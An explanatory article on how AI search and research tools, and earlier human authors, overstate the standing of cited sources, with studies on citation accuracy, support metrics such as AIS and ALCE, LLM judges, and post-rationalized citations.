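# Authority Inflation: How AI Systems Misstate the Standing of Their Sources

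## What a source's standing is and how an answer can misstate it

Authority inflation occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system describes or uses a source as if its standing were higher than it is. The opposite error is called deflation. A source's standing is whatever entitles it to be believed or obeyed: its author, its type, the review it went through, its legal force, whether it is still current, and how far other sources agree with it. Chatbots and AI search engines answer questions with links to web pages, papers and court rulings, and often describe these sources with phrases such as "a study found", "the court held" or "experts agree".

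Take an invented preprint, a manuscript that its authors have posted online before any journal has had experts check it. In the trial it describes, 48 volunteers fell asleep sooner after a magnesium drink. An AI system could pass this on in at least five ways:

1. "A preprint reports, in 48 volunteers, that a magnesium drink brought sleep on sooner." This is accurate.
2. "A study found that a magnesium drink brings sleep on sooner." The review status and the sample have gone, and a result about 48 people has become a rule about everyone.
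3. "A peer-reviewed study found that a magnesium drink brings sleep on sooner." This adds a check by outside experts that never took place.
4. "Research shows that a magnesium drink brings sleep on sooner." Now there seem to be other studies pointing the same way.
5. "Scientists agree that a magnesium drink brings sleep on sooner." This adds the assent of a whole profession.

medRxiv, a server on which medical researchers post preprints, warns readers that its articles "report information that has not yet been accepted or endorsed" by the scientific or medical community. So "scientists agree" flatly contradicts a notice from the site that hosts the source. The link would be the same under all five sentences, though, and a reader who clicked it would find the magnesium result right there.

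### The ways to misstate standing

| What the answer misstates | The source | The answer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | A senator's opinion at a hearing | A plain fact with no speaker |
| Type of document | A mattress company's blog post | "Research" |
| Review status | A preprint | "A published study" |
| Legal force | A dissent, the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the result | "The court held" |
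| Currency | A paper that the journal has since retracted (withdrawn) | "A 2019 study found" |
| One voice or a consensus | One laboratory's result | "Experts agree" |
| Certainty | "may contribute to" | "causes" |

The senator example comes from a real study. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) questioned three AI tools about 300 documents on the proposed American ban of TikTok, and an answer turned a senator's opinion into an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. AI systems can also invent a source's standing. The tools made up descriptions of documents, for instance that an article was "written for a general audience", with nothing in the text to support them.

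Currency differs from the other rows because an incorrect description of a source's standing may once have been true. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) includes among its legal checks whether a source has the status an answer gives it, and uses *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as an example. An answer that treats that ruling's test for abortion restrictions as controlling law describes a standard that applied until the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs*.

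Certainty is a borderline member of the list, because a hedge such as "may" is part of what the source claims, not part of its rank. It belongs here because an answer that drops the hedge cites the source for something its author declined to vouch for. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give the example of a radiology report that listed lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan. A model's paraphrase gave lung disease as the explanation. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, distinguishes between the evidence for a claim, the strength of its wording, and its acceptance by other researchers. An answer can copy a paper's strong wording exactly and still overstate how many researchers accept the claim.

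### Three other faults

An invented source has no standing to inflate. Chatbots do cite papers that do not exist, but dedicated academic search tools almost never do, according to Aaron Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore and checked 100 of their references. These tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Their remaining errors are mistakes in bibliographic details and real papers cited for claims they do not support.

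That last error is a failure of support, meaning that the source's text does not bear out the claim attached to it. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine a user who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for appeal is 30 days. An answer that says yes and cites the federal rule on 30-day appeals relies on a genuine, binding rule and ranks it correctly. But the answer is wrong, because a different paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

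An answer can use a poor source and still describe it accurately. "A company that sells magnesium drinks claims on its blog that they help" is a weak basis for a medical answer and would score poorly on a test of suitability (whether a type of source is credible enough for the subject), but readers can tell what the source is. They can't if the answer cites a preprint with the words "a peer-reviewed study found". A checker who looks only at whether the source exists and supports the claim can miss this error, because the preprint is real and its text may support the finding.

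### How a system makes a cited answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool* and the equivalent developer guides from Google and OpenAI describe the route. Information about a source's standing can be lost at any point along it.

When an AI system searches for sources, a language model, the kind of AI that generates text, writes one or more queries, and a search engine ranks material against them. Some systems rank single paragraphs, and a paragraph from the middle of a paper does not include the paper's title. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) examined retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and then writes from them. Adding the title to the start of every indexed paragraph greatly improved the system's ability to find the right evidence, so the plain index had been missing basic information about which document each paragraph came from. Developers can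 also restrict a search to chosen sites, but this helps less than it might because a newspaper's site holds both reporting and opinion columns.

The search returns a short record, or snippet, for each page. Anthropic lists an address, a title, the content, and the date the site last changed. Google gives an address and a title, and in its own example the title is only a domain name, "aljazeera.com". None of the three companies documents a field for type of document, peer review or retraction. The date can also mislead, because the main claim on a page updated last week may be ten years old.

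**Reading.** The model may then read a full page or only part of it. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let the model write code that filters the results before it reads them. A filter built to find sleep times could keep the paragraph with the result and remove the preprint notice above it. Paywalls have a similar effect because they often leave only the abstract available. Thelwall had a model rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result, and in six of the journals the discussion section was the most cautious part. These ratings come from one model and cover one publisher's journals, but they suggest that some of the caution is in sections that a system limited to abstracts doesn't receive.

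Language models can recognize a retraction when the text they are given is labeled as retracted, but they seldom recall one from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. Depending on the model, they failed to identify 82 to 88% of the papers as retracted, often explaining that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction. The study also happened to include three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and when the models were given the full text of these, they got eight of nine verdicts right. Models may recall few retractions because their training data seldom mentions them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) checked 145 retracted papers in a corpus of scientific text and found that the corpus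 didn't mention the retraction for 79% of them.

**Drafting.** A model may leave information about a source out of its answer even when it was given that information. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026), researchers added information about sources to the passages that models read, and none of the answers made explicit use of it. Scores on one set of questions still rose slightly. One hypothesis in the paper is that a credible name makes a model more likely to answer from its own memory when the passages don't contain enough information. If that is right, a source's name can add credibility to a claim the source never made.

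Finally, the system adds citation markers that link passages in its answer to sources. Anthropic's citations quote up to 150 characters of the page, which is enough for the magnesium result but hardly enough to include the preprint notice as well. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites, so two links under "scientists agree" don't show how many sources it consulted. Markers also look the same whether they lead to a supreme court judgment or a forum post.

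### Why direction matters

A system inflates authority only if it overstates its sources' standing more often than it understates it. A system that mislabels sources at random is careless, so a test has to record whether each error overstates or understates the source's standing.

Suppose a simple ladder for medicine: a blog post on step 1, a preprint on step 2, a peer-reviewed study on step 3, and a clinical guideline that states a consensus on step 4. The error is the step the answer assigns minus the step the source occupies. A system describes four sources:

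| Source | Description in the answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Peer-reviewed study | +2 |
| Preprint | Preprint | 0 |
| Guideline | Peer-reviewed study | −1 |
| Another preprint | Peer-reviewed study | +1 |

Three of the four descriptions are wrong, so the error rate is 75%. The mean shift is (2 + 0 − 1 + 1) / 4 = +0.5, or half a step upward. Another system with errors of +2, 0, −1 and −1 would have the same error rate but a mean shift of zero.

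The mean treats every step as equally large, though the gap between a blog post and a preprint may matter more or less than the gap between a preprint and a reviewed study. It also depends on which sources are in the test. The scale runs from step 1 to step 4, so a system that picked labels at random with equal probability would average 2.5. On a test of only preprints, which are at step 2, that would look like inflation of half a step. A fair test needs sources from all four steps, or at least a comparison with random guessing.

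Error rate and net shift can differ widely in real data. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, compared 663 press releases with the abstracts of the papers they announced, using a four-step scale of claim strength from "no relationship" to "causes". The press releases, all written by people before chatbots, exaggerated the abstract's claim in 144 cases, matched it in 406 and downplayed it in 113. The error rate was 39%, but because 22% exaggerated and 17% downplayed, the net shift was only about 5 percentage points toward exaggeration. Belem and colleagues also counted the two directions separately and found that most of the language models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a text's certainty as to lower it.

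A difference in percentage points is one percentage minus another. One Claude model in that study changed the certainty of 48.1% of scientific findings when it paraphrased them and 74.8% when it rewrote them as news. The rise is 26.7 percentage points, or 56% of the starting figure. Both numbers are correct, but reporting the rise as 56 percentage points would make it look about twice as large as it is.

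How sources rank differs from field to field. According to a critical blog post at Bucknell University, AI researchers no longer treat the word "preprint" as a warning, and they cite and build on preprints much as they do on publications. Calling a preprint "a published paper" is a smaller error in AI research than in medicine. In law, a source's standing can also depend on the jurisdiction of the person asking. A California trial court's order, for example, is not binding in a housing dispute in British Columbia.

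### Who does the grading

A large test has too many sources and descriptions for human readers to place each one on the ladder, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of other models. The judge receives the source, the answer and a question. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), for example, includes a checklist question about whether a summary raises a speculative idea "to the status of an established fact".

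Belem and colleagues showed their judge an original and its rewrite without revealing which was which, asked which sounded more certain, then swapped the order and asked again. If the judge chose a different text the second time, they counted a tie. Compared with ratings from 129 people, the judge's verdicts correlated more strongly with the group's average view than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). This is somewhat reassuring, but the people agreed rather little with one another, so their average was an imprecise standard.

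Simple percentages flatter a judge. If 10 answers in 100 inflate their source, a judge that marks all 100 "accurate" agrees with a careful human 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each handed out labels at their usual rates without looking. For the lazy judge, chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. By convention, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, and the band above that as substantial. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a judge with 80% raw agreement and a κ of only 0.59. For ladders, a weighted version of κ penalizes a two-step disagreement more than a one-step one.

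A judge's agreement with people is best compared with how well people agree with each other on the same task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in AI models, κ was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. Not every judge comes that close. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with a human benchmark of 0.80, and half reached its top tier.

Agreement among judges is weaker evidence, because they can share a bias. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian test of document search, LLM judges agreed with one another at 0.63 to 0.91, but their agreement with people was mostly moderate, partly because they tended to score too high. That bias harms a signed measure more than random error, which only makes the result less precise. If a judge consistently rates descriptions too high, it will make a system appear to inflate its sources' standing when it doesn't.

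## Before language models: how human authors inflated their sources

Human authors misstated the standing of their sources long before chatbots. Researchers have studied this habit for about forty years, mostly in medicine. An AI error rate is hard to interpret without their figures for how often people make the same mistakes.

### A hypothesis becomes a fact

Many specialists in sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, came to believe that patients' muscle fibers produce and are damaged by β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009), a neurologist at Harvard, traced how this belief spread, but ran no experiments to test whether it was true.

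He started from 766 papers in PubMed, an index of medical literature, that might mention the protein or its precursors in connection with muscle disease. Of these, 242 discussed whether the molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle. He collected every statement on that question and the papers cited for it. This gave him a network of papers linked by 675 citations, of which 636 supported the claim, 21 were critical and 18 were neutral. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data on the claim.

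Four papers had original data that supported the claim, and all four came from one laboratory. None included a count of the affected muscle fibers. Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers.

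Later papers cited these ten 214 times, and 94% of the citations went to the four supportive ones. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. Greenberg calls this citation bias. Hostility to rival laboratories doesn't seem to explain it, because the laboratory behind the four supportive papers also wrote two of the critical ones. The researchers who wrote one of those two never cited its findings again, though they made 104 citations to other original data on β amyloid.

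Review articles multiplied the effect. If a review cites four laboratory papers and ten later papers cite the review, 40 two-step paths lead back to the laboratory papers without any new experiments. Greenberg calls this amplification. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold, while the number of supportive paths rose 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random.

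Authors also created facts through citation, which Greenberg calls invention. One paper had suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for the idea that β amyloid comes first, nine led to papers with no statement about timing. In another case, researchers had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three later papers cited this finding as support for the claim, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

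The plainest authority inflation was in the reference lists. Seven papers cited 12 abstracts as if they were full papers, which made it look as though reviewers had checked methods and data that nobody had published. One reference changed "A333-4" in a journal supplement to pages "333-334" of the journal itself, so even a reader who studied the reference would have taken it for an ordinary article.

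The habit also appeared in funding applications. Greenberg obtained nine successful proposals to the US National Institutes of Health and found citation bias or invention in eight of them.

To see how much citation bias mattered, he ranked the papers with a method like those search engines use to identify authoritative web pages from the links between them. All ten top papers endorsed the claim, and six had no data on whether the protein is present in patients' muscle. He then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. In that network, five of the six neglected critical papers ranked as authorities.

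Greenberg studied only one claim, which he chose for its importance to patients, so his counts can't show how common such distortions are. But there are signs of the pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar network for surgery on cancers that have spread to the lungs, with heavy mutual citation among believers and only two citations of a paper that questioned the operation. In research on the chemical bisphenol A, publications that reported harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that didn't, according to *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*.

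Authors can inflate their sources without intending to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecturer admits leaving a contrary twin study out of talks for a year or two, despite knowing its findings well and having worked with its authors.

### The five-sentence letter

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University Medical Center. They had examined files on 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic, and found four reasonably well-documented addictions among patients with no history of addiction. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The five-sentence letter gives no information about doses, length of treatment or what happened after patients went home. Its title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", omits the condition that patients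 had no history of addiction.

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 citations of the 1980 letter up to March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters that the journal printed at about the same time. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed the letter's conclusions. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that the patients were in the hospital. At least 322 articles, more than half of the total, must therefore have done both.

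The 72.2% is not purely a misquotation rate, because "addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids" is very nearly the letter's own title. The damage came from applying the result to people with chronic pain, who take opioids at home for months or years. Citations of the letter rose sharply after the opioid OxyContin was introduced in 1995.

Some authors exaggerated the letter's standing as well as its findings. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reproduces several examples from the appendix to the 2017 analysis. A 1998 article described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". In 2001, another used the letter to support a complaint that doctors were ignoring "solid data". As late as 2014, authors writing about morphine for cancer called the letter "Porter and Jick's study", though the association considers even the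 word "study" a stretch.

Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis. They counted citations but had no data on what doctors read or prescribed. They also note that OxyContin's manufacturer pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and regulators about the risk of addiction, so the letter would not have been the only influence. The journal has since attached an editor's note to the letter, which Becker, writing in the *BMJ*, calls unprecedented.

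Even articles about how the letter was misquoted get its details wrong. CBS News reported four addictions among nearly 40,000 patients "given powerful pain drugs", when fewer than 12,000 had received any. This mistake makes the addiction rate look less than a third of what the letter reported. A Rutgers University page, *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin*, counts one sentence too few in the letter and reports only two of the four addictions. It also calls Sam Quinones's *Dreamland*, a work of journalism about the crisis, a novel, a rare case of understating a source's standing.

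### How often medical authors misquote

Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that the reference numbers in medical writing "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with this remark and is one of several attempts to measure how often his warning holds true.

The latest review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), pooled 46 studies in which researchers had compared a total of 32,074 quotations with their sources. A quotation here means any claim with a reference attached, whether or not it repeats the source's words. The pooled error rate was 16.9%, and the rate of major errors was 8.0%.

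A major error seriously misrepresents the source, usually because the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one early example, authors stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error doesn't invalidate the main claim. For example, one author wrote "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding from another paper.

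If a test of an AI system counts only claims that the cited source fails to support, the 8.0% rate of major errors is the fairer comparison. The comparison also depends on whether the test counts flawed citations or flawed answers. If each citation had an independent 8% chance of a major error, 57% of answers with ten citations would contain at least one. A test that reports the share of flawed answers could therefore make an AI system look far worse than medical authors even if its citations were equally reliable.

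Total error rates vary widely around the average, and a new study of the same kind could plausibly find a rate anywhere from an estimated 5% to 46%. Differences in grading may explain some of this variation, although raters agreed fairly well in the seven studies that reported agreement (mean κ = 0.73).

Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s, even though their estimate of the total error rate is lower than in their earlier review. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the rate at 25.4%, and the drop to 16.9% comes almost entirely from a change in how they calculate it. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, and some studies report only the number of references they checked. The newer analysis estimates the number of quotations in those studies, which enlarges the denominator. Applied to the 28 studies in the older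 review, the new method gives 17.0%.

These rates are a baseline for support but only a rough guide to authority inflation. They don't separate errors that make a source look stronger from errors that make it look weaker. They also exclude selective citation, so an author who cited the four supportive myositis papers accurately and ignored the other six would have a perfect score.

### Press releases and the news that follows

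A study of university publicity did record the direction in which claims shifted. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and 668 news stories. They looked for advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's, and results from animals, cells or simulations presented as results about people. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, with "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" near the middle and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" at the top.

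| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Non-human results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in health news was already in the press releases that universities sent to journalists, who usually get the blame. Scientists normally approve these releases before they go out. The evidence is observational, so a journalist who never opened the press release could have misread the same paper in the same way, though other research suggests that press releases are the main source of science news.

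The paper also reports the link for causal claims as an odds ratio of 20, which is easy to misread as "20 times as common". Exaggeration was about four and a half times as common in news that followed an exaggerated release (81%, against 18% otherwise). Odds divide the number of stories that exaggerated by the number that didn't, so the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the percentages.

Exaggeration didn't clearly increase news coverage. Of the press releases with inflated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Such exaggeration may also be correctable, since Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report fewer causal overstatements in the years after the 2014 study.

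The percentages in the table count only exaggeration relative to the paper. Wright and Augenstein found that press releases also downplay papers, so the net shift could be much smaller than a gross rate of 33%. On the other hand, papers exaggerate too, and the percentages leave this out because Sumner and colleagues used each paper as the baseline. An abstract, for example, may state a result more strongly than the body of the paper does.

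### What models may have learned from this text

Language models train on large collections of text that include papers, news and web pages. These collections probably contain many more confident references to the 1980 letter than copies of it, and probably often attach phrases such as "studies have shown" to sources that don't justify them. Retracted papers without a retraction notice add to the problem. But the collections now also include many articles about how authors misused the letter, and the great majority of medical quotations are accurate.

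None of these studies shows that models learn to inflate sources from human writing. Baethge and Jergas think AI may pass on existing quotation errors but may also help to detect them, and they consider the overall effect impossible to predict. A model could just as well inflate a source because its search tool omitted the preprint notice. Developers could test whether models copy the habit by training two models on the same text, with the misquotations corrected for one, and comparing how the two describe sources that were not in the training text.

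## From 2021: citations scored by whether the source supports the claim

Baethge and Jergas pooled studies of whether medical references support the sentences that cite them. The main standard for AI citations applies the same test. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google named it Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021).

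### The "according to" test

Under AIS, a system has to supply a source with each statement. The statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to [source], [statement]." Suppose a Wikipedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968. The statement "Harrison was 25 when the album came out" passes even though the paragraph doesn't give his age, because a reader can work it out from the dates.

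Raters work in two stages. They first see the answer without its source and decide whether they understand all of it, since they can't check "he was 25" without knowing who "he" is. Then they see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at first kept raters strict, because people tend to forgive a vague answer when the source fills in the gaps.

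Under the instructions, an answer fails if it is misleadingly worded, omits important context or changes even a slight detail, so a careful rater should reject "causes" when the source has "may contribute to". But raters don't consider whether the source is credible. Rashkin and colleagues put "source quality" outside the scope of AIS and expected other measures to cover it. They also avoided judging whether statements are true.

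*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a system built around a similar idea. GopherCite answers a question and adds a quotation as evidence. A special syntax forces the quotation to match the retrieved document word for word, which rules out invented quotations but does not make an unreliable document reliable. Human raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Menick and colleagues warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false.

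### Recall and precision

Human rating is slow and expensive. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates it. ALCE has 3,000 questions, a third of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, a system finds 100-word passages and writes an answer in which each statement, usually a sentence, cites up to three of them.

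An entailment model, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, does the scoring. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if passage P entails statement s, and 0 if it doesn't. Citation recall measures how many statements have full support:

recall(s) = 1 if s has a citation and φ(all passages cited for s, s) = 1; otherwise 0

citation recall = sum of recall(s) / number of statements

Citation precision looks for useless citations. A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement without it:

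c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages cited for s, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

citation precision = sum of precision(c) / number of citations

Here is an invented answer with three sentences and four citations:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nuts and seeds contain magnesium." | A, which states this | 1 | A: 1 |
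| "In a trial with 48 volunteers, a magnesium drink brought sleep on sooner." | B, which reports the trial; C, a history of sleeping pills | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| "The drink is safe for people with kidney disease." | D, which only lists the ingredients | 0 | D: 0 |

Citation recall is 2/3 (67%), and citation precision is 2/4 (50%). Passage C scores 0 because B supports the sentence on its own. If B gave the result and C gave the number of volunteers, the sentence would need both, and both would score 1.

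The answer gets the same two scores whether B comes from a journal article, a preprint or the drink manufacturer's blog.

In 2023, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% and a citation precision of 72.5% on ALCE's ambiguous factual questions, but only about 50% for both on the Reddit questions. The entailment model agreed substantially with human raters on recall (κ = 0.70) and moderately on precision (κ = 0.53). It can't detect partial support, so it marks some citations as irrelevant that people would accept.

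Commercial products did no better. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the citations of four search engines that write answers. Recall was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI. Precision ranged from 63.6% to 89.5% and averaged 74.5%, so about a quarter of the citations didn't support their statements. These figures are for products from early 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

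### Deep research agents

Since then, companies have released deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports with citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems, some of them agents and some ordinary AI search tools. They split each answer into statements, removed filler, and had an LLM judge compare the rest with the full text of every source the system had listed. A statement counted as unsupported only if no listed source backed it, whether or not the answer cited that source. The results below date from August 2025, and newer models have since replaced several of these systems.

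| System | Sources listed per answer | Relevant statements without support | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

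A long list of sources did not guarantee that an answer's claims were supported. YouChat listed 57 sources per answer, more than any other system, but didn't cite two-thirds of them and left three-quarters of its relevant statements without support. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues argue that uncited links give a false impression of validation. Listing such links resembles authority inflation, although the answer contains no false statement about any source.

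The large gap between the best and worst systems is more believable than the exact percentages. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on 100 checks). About 15% of the web addresses led to pages that the software couldn't read, often because of a paywall, so a statement whose only support was on such a page would presumably have counted as unsupported. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about seven relevant statements, and 97.5% of such statements were counted as unsupported, yet it also had about six citations, more than half of them accurate. Both can be right if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge had set aside as irrelevant, but that would be odd.

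A low score doesn't tell a developer what went wrong, because several models handle the text before it reaches the reader. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through the three open-source systems at the top of a public ranking in May 2026. In these systems, "searcher" agents summarize web pages, "researcher" agents turn the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The method compares each agent's output with the text that agent received, then works backward from a faulty sentence to the agent that introduced the fault. It separates four faults:

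- The agent wrote something that its input didn't support.
- It relied on input that had no citation.
- It had a citation for the claim but left it out.
- It kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 58.7% of the sentences that needed support had adequate citations. Its orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, and most of these were faulty citations rather than unsupported claims. MS-Agent scored 28.5%, partly because some of its reports cited internal notes that readers couldn't open. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a smaller model, scored 7.1%. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that didn't contain it, which made the statistic appear to have that source's authority.

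Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages were wrong in 0.9% of the sampled sentences, while AI-Q's searcher, which combined all the pages found for a query, was wrong in 62.0%. The systems ran on different models, so the number of documents can't explain the whole difference. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that each merger or rewrite is another chance to lose the source. Hirsch and colleagues didn't examine whether descriptions such as "preprint" survive these steps, but they can probably get lost between agents, just as citation markers can.

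### What a support score misses

Suppose the company that sells the magnesium drink writes on its blog, "Research shows that magnesium brings sleep on sooner." An AI answer repeats the sentence and links to the blog. The answer passes AIS because "According to the blog, research shows that magnesium brings sleep on sooner" is true. It also scores 100% on recall and precision, even though neither the system nor the reader has seen any research.

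If the blog makes the claim without mentioning research, a strict rater should reject the answer because it added "research shows." But an automatic judge could treat those two words as a harmless introduction and check only the claim about magnesium and sleep.

A very strict judge can reject accurate descriptions of a source's standing along with inflated ones. If a passage from the middle of a preprint doesn't identify its source, a judge that sees only that passage would have to reject both "a peer-reviewed study found" and "a preprint reports", because the passage supports neither. The safest way for a developer to get a high score is then to have answers omit the source's standing.

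Scoring citations by support also doesn't measure how substantially a source covers a subject. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI tools on all 102 articles from a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The human reviewers had found that 18 articles discussed the plume substantially and 84 mentioned it only in passing. All three tools correctly identified the 18, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial.

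Each tool classed dozens of minor articles as substantial, and none made the opposite error. A support check would flag few problems, since all 102 articles do mention the Spanish plume. But a review that cited them all as research on the subject would make the field look several times larger than it is. The test covers one topic, and the tools may have used a looser definition of "substantial" than the reviewers did.

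Later tests cover what AIS left out. CiteTrace (2026) scores whether an answer cited the right kind of source, and tests in law check whether an authority has the legal force to justify the claim.

### Citations added after the fact

A citation can pass a support check and still mislead the reader about where a claim came from. A model may produce an answer from memory and then look for a passage that seems to match. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. If a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it, the citation is correct but played no part in the answer. This hardly matters for such a simple fact, but it matters more when a model has learned a medical claim imperfectly and attaches a respectable source that happens to use similar words.

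Wallat and colleagues are the origin of an often repeated figure, that 57% of AI citations are added after the fact. They tested one model, Command R+, on questions that Wikipedia can answer. The model first wrote an answer with citations to five passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different passage and ran the question again. A phrase without context doesn't support a claim, so a model that cited the altered passage seemed to be matching words. They tried three kinds of passage:

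| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had already cited for something else | 55% |

The rates count only cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer. The 57% is the share of those cases in which the test misled one model, under the most effective of three conditions. It doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers are added after the fact. The paper's abstract says "up to 57%", and omitting "up to" presents the highest of three results as a general rate.

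Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control to measure how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

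For relevant but uncited passages, the rate was 9.1% to 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These figures don't correct the 57%, because the control rate in this condition is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original text, in which the model didn't cite the passage. The gap must come from other differences, such as the model, the choice of phrase, or Khan and Bhuyan's decision to count every case and not only those in which the phrase reappeared. The new figures do show that the rate depends heavily on the model and the data.

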